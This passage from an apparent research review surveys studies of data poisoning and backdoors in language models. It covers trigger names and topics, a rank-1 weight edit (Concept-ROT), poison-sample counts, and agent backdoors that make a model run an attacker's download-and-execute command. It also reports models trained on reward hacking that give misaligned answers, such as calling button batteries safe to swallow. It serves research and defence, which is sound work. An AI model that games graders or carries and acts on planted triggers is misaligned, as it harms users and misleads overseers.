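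To limit the damage, Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself, a method called self-distillation. This cut the loss from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Keeping the weights close to their earlier values was much less effective, which seems slightly at odds with the Outlandish experiments, where cancelling large weight changes worked. But the Outlandish runs taught one text at a time and measured where its keyword appeared, while Kaplan and colleagues taught thousands of facts and counted lost answers.

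Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words in a prompt, may also contribute to this leakage. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that as the share of unknown facts in training rose, models' attention to the key entities in a question weakened and their errors became more severe.

### Inferring a city that no text names

New information can also spread in ways that produce correct answers found in no training text. In out-of-context reasoning, a model combines facts from separate training examples and uses the result when none of those examples is in the prompt.

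In the best-known demonstration, *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave five real cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements about the distance and direction of these cities from known ones. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the renamed cities, so the model couldn't copy the name of a neighbour. No statement identified a renamed city or mentioned anything but geography.

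The fine-tuned models correctly named the city behind a code name 56% of the time. In multiple-choice questions about local food, where the wrong answers came from neighbouring countries, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%. So the code name was linked to at least some of what the model already knew about Paris. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them.

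GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but the ability was unreliable on harder tasks, such as identifying which two functions had produced a mixed set of numbers. The city task also needed about 5,000 statements per city, far more than PoisonForge's ten poems. Inferring a hidden identity from distances is presumably much harder than repeating a word.

### How the hidden city gets its identity

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for the change inside the model that makes this possible. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA on a single layer and recorded what the LoRA matrices added to the model's internal state at each word. The additions pointed along almost the same line for every word, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In effect, LoRA had learned one steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that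 pushes the model towards a concept.

The researchers then trained such a vector directly, without LoRA, and added it only where the code name appeared. This worked at least as well as LoRA. They suggest that the base model already has a representation of a city such as Tokyo, which it uses to answer questions about food, language and location, so fine-tuning only has to connect the code name to that representation for the model to answer the other questions.

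On the city task, LoRA produced out-of-context reasoning when applied to one well-chosen layer, but almost none when applied to all layers. The learned vector had little in common with the most obvious candidate, the model's state for the real concept minus its state for the code name. Different training runs also produced noticeably different vectors. There may therefore be many ways to connect a code name to the real concept, so a tester can't assume that the vector will resemble the model's state for "Tokyo".

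The same process can connect unrelated things. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on where invented people lived and, for a fifth of them, which language they spoke. If the people in Paris spoke French, the models inferred that a new resident of Paris spoke French too. But when the training data paired countries with programming languages, the models also tended to infer that a new person from one of those countries coded in the language paired with it. As few as four examples per group were enough.

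The evidence for the arbitrary links is mixed. The researchers ranked ten possible answers by probability, with 0 as the best rank. For real city–language pairs, the correct answer had an average rank between 0 and 0.13. For the arbitrary pairs, the average ranged from 0.15 to 4.55, depending on the model and the subject. Random guessing among the five answers of the right type would give an average rank of 2, and three of the 20 results were no better. Two of those three paired cities with the wrong languages, where the models' existing knowledge works against the new link.

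Huang and colleagues also explain this mathematically, using a one-layer transformer. The model learns to carry the link over to new people when two of its weight matrices are separate, but not when they are merged into one matrix that can express the same functions. With separate matrices, gradient descent favours a compact solution that stores the two linked facts together, whether or not one causes the other.

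Whether a model makes such inferences also depends on when its pretraining stopped. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model, on data from which it could infer a hidden city or function. Some checkpoints supported this out-of-context reasoning while nearby ones did not, even though performance on standard benchmarks was stable. They suspect that the representations needed for it can break and recover during pretraining.

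### New cities that only some tasks can use

All these experiments used models whose pretraining covered an enormous range of text, which makes it hard to tell what they already knew. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built a much smaller world to study how a model takes in a new entity. (An ICLR 2026 workshop abstract, *Divergent Tasks Harm Integration Of New Entities Via Fine-Tuning*, summarizes these fine-tuning results.)

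Park trained a small transformer from scratch on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The training data identified the cities by code numbers and gave the answers to the questions, but never included the cities' coordinates. The model's internal representations still formed a recognizable world map. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, collectively called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the model on 100,000 examples of one kind of question about them, mixed with some of the original data.

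Training on angle questions about Atlantis helped the model with all the other kinds of question, but after training on distance questions, it could use the new cities only in distance questions. If the model used a single map for every kind of question, learning where Atlantis lies from one kind should have helped with all the others.

Training on the distance task also undermined what the model learned from other tasks. Park fine-tuned the model on each of the 21 pairs of tasks, expecting each pair to do at least as well as the better of its two tasks alone. Pairs that included distance often did worse. This training impaired the model's use of the new cities rather than its knowledge of the old ones.

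Park used 4,000 of the old cities to fit a linear formula that reads a city's coordinates from the model's internal representation, then applied it to the new Atlantis cities. After training that included distances, the errors were almost ten times as large as after training on other tasks. A model that had seen Atlantis during pretraining placed its cities as accurately as any others, so the Atlantic location didn't cause the errors. Park concludes that distance training stores new cities in "hidden spaces" that the other tasks don't use.

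It is unclear why distance behaves this way. When Park trained separate models on one task each, the distance models' representations resembled the others least, and this partly predicted which tasks would share new cities. But that is a correlation, and distance is the only clear example of such a "divergent" task. The model is also tiny and was trained only on geometry, so the finding may not carry over to language models.

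Chance differences in pretraining also affect how a model generalizes from fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 models in almost the same world, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They fine-tuned each model on a new angle task, using cities either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on mixtures of the two. The models had similar pretraining losses, but their accuracy on the mixtures ranged from 7% to 50%. Most had learned the training task well, with a median accuracy of 89% on new questions of the same kind.

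The internal map was the cause. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying the true coordinates raised accuracy on the mixtures from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates didn't help. Copying the internal representations of a good model into two poor ones raised their accuracy to 27% and 28%, but training them to imitate its outputs left them at about 7%. Two models can therefore look alike in ordinary tests but spread the same new information very differently.

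## How a name or topic becomes a trigger across many tasks

A name in a prompt can change how a model handles tasks that the poisoned examples never covered. Researchers demonstrated this in 2023 with the name "James Bond". Later studies used entire topics as triggers, and the planted behaviour changed from producing a wrong label to issuing a command that an AI agent runs on the user's computer.

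### One name, many tasks

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's T5 language model on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets. Half of the datasets were for classifying text as positive or negative, and the other half for classifying it as toxic or not. To five of the ten, they added negative texts that mentioned James Bond but had favourable labels.

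They then inserted "James Bond" into negative texts from 13 datasets that the model hadn't trained on, ranging from food reviews to hate speech. After training with 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters gave 92.8% of these texts the favourable label. Its accuracy on ordinary texts didn't get worse.

Wrong labels are easy to spot, so the researchers also tried correctly labelled examples, many of them lukewarm reviews. A hundred of these produced a rate of 55.6%, and 400 produced 77.6%. The same method with wrong labels also worked with a negative trigger phrase, turning "this talentless actor" into a sign of praise.

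All 13 test datasets still involved some kind of good-or-bad judgement. A second experiment used 756 training tasks and 119 test tasks from other categories, such as writing titles or rephrasing questions. In the poisoned examples, the trigger phrase was the entire answer. On the test tasks, inserting the phrase into the input lowered the poisoned models' scores by 39.3 points on average. It also lowered an unpoisoned model's score by about 8 points, partly because the reference answers still contained the original names. Although the poisoned models were trained to output the phrase, they seldom did, and their answers averaged two characters.

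How far the trigger spread across tasks depended on how many tasks contained poisoned examples. When Wan and colleagues put 756 poisoned examples into only two tasks, the trigger phrase lowered scores on the test tasks by 10.6 points, barely more than it did without poisoning. When they spread the same number over 18 tasks, the drop varied between runs from 8 to 43.5 points. With 36 tasks, it was 43 to 46 points in every run. In PoisonForge, by contrast, all ten poisoned examples come from one task, and the task itself becomes the trigger.

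### Changing a model's opinion of a person

Poisoning can also have subtler effects than a wrong label. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) used it to slant free-form answers. They had an OpenAI model answer questions about Joe Biden under an extra instruction to be subtly negative, then paired the answers with the original questions, leaving the instruction out. A model trained on these pairs behaves as if someone had added the missing instruction to every question about Biden, which is why the method is named after a "virtual prompt".

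The target model was Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Without poisoned examples, none of its answers to 200 test questions about Biden were negative. With 26 poisoned examples (0.05% of the data), 26% of the answers were negative. This rose to 40% with 52 examples and 44.5% with 520, and adding more made no difference. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so 52 examples may have worked as well as 520.

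The plateau occurs because some questions ask for plain facts, such as whose vice president Biden was, and leave no room for a slant. Even the OpenAI model, when given the instruction directly, was negative in only 44% of its answers.

The same attack raised the share of negative answers about the company OpenAI from 6% to 72%, but about abortion only from 10% to 32%. The OpenAI model with the explicit instruction reached 76.5% and 34% on these topics, so the attack came close to its ceiling on both. The gap between topics may therefore be due more to the questions than to the model's resistance. Yan and colleagues instead suspect that opinions on a much-debated subject are harder to override because the model saw so much text about it in pretraining.

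Two comparisons show that the model needed examples that paired Biden's name with negative answers. Adding 520 questions about Biden with ordinary answers left the rate of negative answers at 0.5%. Applying the negative instruction to randomly chosen questions, most of which presumably had nothing to do with Biden, raised the rate only to 10.5%. The poisoned model also treated comparable topics almost normally.

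The test is easier than the James Bond one in one respect. ChatGPT wrote the training and test questions by the same procedure, so the test questions are new but may be of the same kinds as the training questions. The attack also worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo, a larger commercial model. When fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface, the model gave negative answers about Biden 29% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

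The same method can make a task the trigger. In another experiment, the missing instruction was to insert a harmless line of code into every Python program. The line appeared in 39.6% of Python answers but only 3% of Java answers.

### A whole concept as the trigger

A tester could check for a trigger such as "Biden" by using the name in prompts. Fendley and colleagues describe a broader move from fixed words to concepts, in which the poisoned texts share a theme but no particular phrase. A topic such as computer science is harder to test for because it can come up in many wordings.

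Grimes, Christiani and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-ROT*, made such subjects into triggers without any poisoned training data. They edited the weights of one layer directly. The edit has a simple form:

new W = W + u dᵀ

Here W is the layer's weight matrix, and d is a direction in the model's internal state that tracks how strongly a text concerns the concept. The vector u is a push towards the planted behaviour, which in this case was answering harmful requests that the model would normally refuse. For an internal state k, the layer's output becomes:

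new output = W k + (d · k) u

Suppose d · k is 10 for a request that involves computer science and 0.5 for one about cooking. The layer then adds 10u to its output in the first case and 0.5u in the second. If u has the right size, only 10u is large enough to change the answer. Changing the size of u changes how closely a text must relate to the subject to trigger the backdoor. Texts on neighbouring subjects presumably produce intermediate values of d · k, so the boundary is unlikely to be sharp.

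The researchers built triggers from eight concepts in three models, making only a small change to the network each time. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, u and d together hold 8,192 numbers. The edit has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA update, so fine-tuning could easily represent such a trigger. But the attacker here needs access to the weights, which makes this model poisoning rather than data poisoning, and the experiment doesn't show how many training examples fine-tuning would need to reach the same weights.

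### The number of poisoned examples or their share

Researchers disagree about how much poisoned data an attacker needs, partly because they measure it in different units. Many studies give a percentage. For example, ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* reports that poisoning 2% of the training data was enough to plant backdoors in AI agents. If the same percentage applied at every scale, large models would be hard to attack, because even a small share of their training data is an enormous amount of text.

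Souly, Rando and colleagues challenged this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. Each dataset included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained three models for each setup, 72 in all.

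One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. They made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Success barely changed even though the share of poisoned text fell more than 20-fold.

Model size and clean data grew together, so their effects could have cancelled out. Larger models may learn more from each document, while extra clean text may dilute the poison. To check, the researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and again found similar success. Their fine-tuning experiment is a cleaner test, in which Llama-3.1-8B learned to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 harmless ones. However, for every poisoned example, the dataset also contained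 a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal, so one kind of clean data grew with the poison.

Most studies that report percentages couldn't test this result, so they don't contradict it. Yan and colleagues kept their dataset at 52,000 examples, so doubling the number of poisoned examples always doubled their share. The pretraining work before Souly and colleagues had the same limitation because it used the same amount of text for models of every size.

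The near-constant number of documents may still differ from one behaviour to another. Gibberish is easy to learn, and the researchers stopped before the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They left open whether more complex behaviour would need more documents.

### A backdoor in an AI agent

A year later, a study of AI agents suggested that it does. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the text, or roughly 500,000 short documents. It was meant to make the models output a command that downloads a script from the attacker's website and runs it.

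The main trigger was any file path that contained the name "anthropic". An attacker could use a trigger like this to target one company, whose own folder names would set it off. The comparison trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads.

They also tried two kinds of poisoned documents. Some stated the rule as a fact, in the style of a changelog or a forum answer. Others were chat transcripts of an assistant following it.

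After pretraining, all the models went through the same clean training. They first learned from about 150,000 examples of shell commands, general questions and safe answers. Preference training then taught them to favour safe responses over unsafe ones, and reinforcement learning rewarded them for solving 200 command-line tasks.

In the 4-billion-parameter model, the documents that stated the rule led to a success rate of 92.7% with the "anthropic" trigger. Hu and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each request and counted the request as a success if at least one contained the command. They justify this count, which is looser than the usual attack success rate, by pointing out that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The figure comparable to the results in PoisonForge is the share of all individual responses that contained the command, which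 was 50.9%, still very high for a behaviour this dangerous.

That argument applies more to some requests than to others. With the rare punctuation marks, 1.8% of individual responses contained the command. If every request carried the same risk, about 44% of requests would produce the command at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the commands came from a small group of vulnerable requests, and an attacker would gain much less by repeating the others.

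The two triggers also came with different kinds of request. The punctuation marks appeared next to ordinary file and log tasks, and the researchers removed any task that involved downloading or installing something. The "anthropic" paths appeared in requests to set up a machine, and at least some of these requests mentioned a remote setup script. The planted command is a much more natural response to these requests, so the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% doesn't come from the triggers alone.

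It is also unclear how much the name itself contributed, because the control tests didn't include the same setup requests with another company's name in the path. The poisoned models may have partly learned to run the command whenever someone asks them to set up a machine. They almost never produced it on ordinary shell tasks, and unpoisoned models never produced it at all. The poisoned models hadn't memorized particular paths, since paths from the poisoned documents worked about as well as new ones (92.2% and 92.0% after the first stage of clean training).

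Chat transcripts were far less effective than stated rules, succeeding 3.2% of the time for the same model and trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a stated rule as something like a belief, which it can apply in a new setting, but learns only a pattern of response from a transcript. This resembles the experiments in which a model learned a hidden city from statements about distances and then answered questions about its food. But the transcripts also used chat formats deliberately different from the agent's, so the models may have tied the behaviour to those formats.

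Smaller doses show how far this is from 250 documents. The following runs used the punctuation trigger and documents that stated the rule:

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Poisoned documents | Share of text | Requests with a hit in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
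| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

With the "anthropic" trigger, 250 documents also failed at all three sizes. These documents were about 200 tokens each, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiments. 2,500 of them contain about as many tokens as the 250 documents that were enough for gibberish, but even 2,500 had an effect of at most 1.4%.

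Neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents explains the hit rates in the table well. The three models trained with 50,000 poisoned documents had hit rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. Each row is a single training run, and repeated runs in this study varied widely, so small differences mean little. The 1.4% hit rate is also close to the background level, since some other poisoned models produced a hit on up to 1% of requests without the trigger. Several runs per row would be needed to tell whether this behaviour also requires a near-constant number of poisoned documents, though a much higher one.

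### Why clean training doesn't remove the link

The clean training of the 4-billion-parameter model barely changed the success rate of the "anthropic" backdoor, which was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The weaker punctuation backdoor had success rates of 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% after the same stages.

Clean training made the backdoor work more often. Straight after pretraining, the average success rate was only 30.2% (1.3% to 85% across the three runs) because the models hadn't yet learned the chat format used in the test. Once they had learned to answer requests with shell commands, they could also answer with the planted command. A developer who tests only the raw model could therefore miss the backdoor.

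The backdoor probably survives clean training because, as in Ren's approximation, a training step mainly affects prompts similar to the one trained on. Clean examples rarely contain the trigger, so few steps directly weaken the backdoor. Clean training should still weaken it a little, because the model uses some of the same weights for prompts with and without the trigger.

Souly and colleagues taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued pretraining it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The trigger's success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%. The speed of the decline depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but because they tested only three mixtures, they drew no conclusion about the cause.

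The type of clean training probably matters as well. ServiceNow reports that a backdoor planted in a base model survived extensive fine-tuning on clean data, and Clarke and colleagues found that some clean data can strengthen a backdoor, so developers who fine-tune a downloaded model can't assume that this will remove one.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

In the agent study, success rose steeply with model size. With the "anthropic" trigger and the looser count, it was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Measured by individual responses, success rose from 0.7% to 10.9% and then 50.9%. The three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% on the looser count, all below the lowest run at 4 billion (87.9%).

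In PoisonForge, by contrast, Sun and colleagues found that model size had almost no effect. The ten examples in PoisonForge only have to make a familiar word more likely, whereas the agent has to retain a rule from one-thousandth of its pretraining text through several rounds of later training, then apply it in a format that the poisoned documents never used. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining such a rare association through the later training. Sun and colleagues tested their models directly after the poisoned fine-tuning, so the association did not have to survive any later training.

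The comparison between sizes was also cleaner in the agent study, because its three models shared one architecture and one set of training data. PoisonForge compared finished models from five families, which differ in much more than size, and those differences could hide a moderate effect of size.

Alternatively, size may matter mainly among small models. When "James Bond" was the trigger, the share of wrong labels more than doubled between 770 million and 3 billion parameters, then levelled off because it was already near 100%. The slant against Biden changed little between 7 and 13 billion parameters, though that attack had also reached its ceiling. But Souly and colleagues cite earlier work that found larger models more susceptible to poisoning, and other work in which backdoors survived better in large models, so size may still matter above a few billion parameters.

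For some behaviours, larger models are less affected. When Wan and colleagues trained models to give useless answers, the trigger lowered the 770-million-parameter model's score by 36.9 points and the 11-billion-parameter model's by 25. The planted line of Python code also appeared less often in the output of the 13-billion-parameter Alpaca than in that of the 7-billion one. Yan and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at ignoring the line because it is irrelevant to the request and acts like noise in the data. That explanation does not apply to a rule that reads like a fact about the world, as in the poisoned changelogs.

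## Why the model links a behaviour to a name or to the task

If every poisoned example contains both the name Michael and a request for a list of numbers, the planted behaviour could be linked to either one. Clean examples of the same request without the name rule out the request, because they don't contain the behaviour. Adding clean data can therefore create a backdoor that the poisoned examples alone would not have produced. Clarke and colleagues call this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

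### German from lists of numbers

The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German words. A model can still pick up a trait from such data, an effect called subliminal learning. Without the German instruction, the same model wrote clean lists for users with other names or no name. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on the lists and gave them everyday prompts such as "Tell me a short story."

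Copies trained only on the poisoned lists never answered in German, even to Michael. Copies trained on those lists plus 100,000 clean ones answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. The poisoned lists made up less than 5% of this larger dataset. In Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, adding the clean lists raised the rate for Michael from 0% to 98.7%.

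When the researchers held the total at 30,000 lists, the share of German answers to Michael rose from 0% with no poison to 58.7% with 30% poison, then fell back to 0% with 100% poison. In a second set of runs, the share was only 36.7% with 30% poison and peaked at 35% poison, so the height and position of the peak are uncertain.

The choice of name also affects which links a model learns. In one experiment, a single model was trained on poisoned lists for five languages at once. When the names were Wilhelm, Pierre, Carlos, Dmitri and Juma, it answered each in the matching language, although its Swahili for Juma was repetitive. When the names were Kevin, Brian, Nancy, Gary and Susan, it learned only the links to German and French. A model's existing associations with a name probably make some links easier to plant than others. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports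 a similar asymmetry. Poisoned examples mixed with clean ones made a model more positive about Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan, but the same method couldn't make it more positive about Reagan when a prompt mentioned Catholicism.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

More data also means more training steps, which could have caused the effect. To check, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the 5,000 poisoned lists for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture took. The model processed each list about 210 times and never answered in German. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate was at most 4.0%. The researchers didn't repeat this check for the smaller mixtures, but the runs with 30,000 lists all had the same number of steps and still showed the effect.

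Repetition isn't necessary either. Models that went once through 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists answered Michael in German 84.0% of the time.

Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the German answers in all nine settings tested, including some where the rate had been above 90%. A name that never occurs in training can't become a trigger, so part of this result was unavoidable. But no student picked up German as a general habit either, which was possible because the poisoned lists still came from a model instructed to use German.

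The effect also requires some clean data that resembles the poison. When general instructions from Alpaca replaced all the clean lists, the German answers disappeared. When they replaced only half the lists, Michael still got some German answers. The rate, previously 33.6%, dropped to 28.4% with one set of answers to the instructions and to 10.4% with another.

The clean lists don't have to be sensible continuations. When random integers replaced them, Gemma still answered Michael in German 38% to 46% of the time, compared with 88% to 98% when the original model wrote the lists. Qwen3-8B showed no consistent effect with random integers.

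### Old bird names and reward hacking

The number lists are unusual because the German reaches the student model through patterns that no reader can see. In another experiment, the poison was 208 bird names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since gone out of use. When Michael asked for a bird, the answer was one of these names, while James and Alice got names from the same book that are still in use.

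Clarke and colleagues then asked general questions, such as how many states are in the US, and had another model judge whether the answers came from a 19th-century persona. When fine-tuned on 600 poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9%, while the average for James and Alice stayed at or below 6.1%.

The judge overcounted 19th-century answers. The researchers reread 220 of Gemma's answers that it had counted as 19th-century and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. A stricter reader accepted 27.5% of a subsample of 40. The real rates may be half the judge's figures or lower. But even the stray old-fashioned fragments appeared only in answers to Michael, so the link to the name looks real.

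Training on the 600 poisoned examples alone also involved far fewer steps than training on the mixture. Runs with 5,000 examples each give a fairer comparison. In those runs, Qwen3-8B showed the persona at most 4.9% of the time when all the examples were poisoned, but 39% to 61% of the time when 2% to 15% of them were.

The most effective clean examples gave modern names for the same birds. With 4% poison, 60.1% of Qwen3-8B's answers showed the persona when the clean examples gave modern names, compared with 39.8% when they gave old names that are still in use. The modern names may work better because the bird is the same in both sets, which leaves fewer differences for the model to learn from. When the clean data was general instructions, at most one answer in 200 showed the persona.

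The effect also extends to harmful behaviour. In the School of Reward Hacks dataset, the assistant games a stated scoring rule. For example, when the user scores a definition by its share of technical terms, the assistant stuffs the definition with them. The researchers paired these answers with a system prompt that set passing the grading script as the only goal. This is an inoculation prompt, an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, used in training so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks, under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

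Every training set had 970 examples. After training on reward hacks alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth of the examples were reward hacks, the rate was 15.7%. One of these answers assured a worried user that button batteries are safe to swallow. Under the ordinary assistant prompt, the rate was 4.5%, so a tester who used only that prompt would have missed the increase.

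These figures come from the best of five checkpoints in each run, which inflates them slightly. This can't explain the rise to 15.7%, because a model trained only on clean examples scored 5.4% by the same method. The exact inoculation prompt also wasn't necessary, since the model gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time with a similar prompt that asked it to work successfully for the user and didn't mention grading.

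Common datasets could partly replace the matched clean examples. The rate was 9.7% with Alpaca, 8.8% with coding instructions, 7.6% with science and logic questions and 6.0% with maths problems. Alpaca had no effect on the number lists, but it is much more similar to the reward-hacking tasks, which are short everyday requests.

### What a digit classifier learns

A small image classifier shows the ambiguity more directly. Clarke and colleagues took a network that could already read handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label 7. The training data also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network could fit these examples by learning to output 7 for any image with the patch, or for any image of a digit from 0 to 4.

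The network mostly learned to associate the label 7 with the digits 0 to 4 rather than with the patch. It labelled 83.5% of the digits 0 to 4 as 7 even without the patch, but only 9.8% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the patch. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the rate for 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the patch rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the network labelled at most 0.3% of these digits as 7.

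Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the amount of data wasn't responsible. All the runs also had the same number of training steps. The network learned more about the patch in the large mixture, even though it processed each poisoned image about eight times, compared with 38 times without the added images.

For the digits 0 to 4 themselves, the patch almost always produced a 7, whether or not the training data included the clean images. For these digits, the clean data only confined an existing behaviour to images with the patch. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of confinement in large language models. Training on insecure code alone makes GPT-4o misbehave on many unrelated prompts. When the code was mixed with ordinary helpful answers, the rate of misaligned answers fell below 0.4%, even when insecure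 code made up 90% of the mix. But a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string raised the rate to 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%.

In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip. In both experiments, the harmful data was of a kind that causes misalignment even without clean data mixed in. Even so, on some questions the insecure-code models misbehaved most at an intermediate share of insecure code, and less at higher shares.

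### How the behaviour divides between task and name

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a formula to data while keeping its coefficients small. Let t be the part of the behaviour that the model ties to the task and m the part it ties to the name, with the full behaviour counting as 1. Training then looks for the t and m that minimize

cost = n_p (1 − t − m)² + q n_c t² + a t² + c m²

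Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. Each poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so t and m together should account for the full behaviour. The clean examples contain the task without the behaviour. The number q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the name.

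The last two terms penalize moving away from the base model. They have the same effect as adding *a* examples with only the task and *c* examples with only the name, none of which show the behaviour.

The researchers assume that a is much smaller than c. The request and the list format fill most of each example, so the network presumably represents them strongly, and a slight change in how it responds to them can produce the behaviour. The name is a single word, so linking the behaviour to it would need a larger change. When all the training data is poisoned, the smallest change that fits the data therefore ties the behaviour to the task. But a request for a short story doesn't contain the number task, so the model doesn't produce German.

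Clean examples change the balance, because the two terms with t² add up to (a + q n_c) t². Every clean example makes it more expensive to tie the behaviour to the task. At the minimum, a small change in t or m no longer lowers the cost, which gives

n_p (1 − t − m) = (a + q n_c) t = c m

The unlearned part, the task's part and the name's part are therefore proportional to 1/n_p, 1/(a + q n_c) and 1/c. Since the three parts add up to 1, the name's part, which the researchers call L, is

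L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

L is the fraction of the behaviour that the model should show when a chat prompt contains the name. Suppose a = 50, c = 1,500, n_p = 5,000 and q = 1 (the values of a and c are illustrative, not measured). Without clean data, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03, and 96% of the behaviour is linked to the task. Adding 5,000 clean examples reduces the last term from 30 to about 0.3, which raises L to 0.63. With 100,000 clean examples, L is 0.76.

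Lowering q makes the clean data less useful:

| Match between clean and poisoned task (q) | L with no clean examples | L with 5,000 | L with 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

At q = 0.1, 100,000 clean examples are equivalent to 10,000 perfectly matched ones, so a large dataset can have a strong effect even if it is only loosely related.

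L can't exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), however much clean data there is. This limit is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples and 0.21 for 400, which fits the finding that a minimum number of poisoned examples is needed. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 100,000 clean lists plus 400 poisoned ones, it never answered Michael in German, but it did so 18.0% of the time with 500 poisoned lists and 70.0% with 1,500.

The formula also suggests that clean examples should have the opposite effect on task-level poisoning. Clean poems, which PoisonForge left out, should make it harder to link Guatemala to poetry, but this remains a prediction.

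Measurements inside two of the German-trained models support the explanation. The instruction to answer in German shifts the original model's internal state in a certain direction. In a model trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, prompts with the name Michael moved the state 14% as far in that direction as the instruction does, and prompts with other names moved it 7% as far. The model had shifted slightly towards German for all names, but not enough to affect its answers. In a model trained on 5,000 of those lists plus 100,000 clean ones, the shift was 82% for Michael and about 4% for other names.

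### What the formula leaves unexplained

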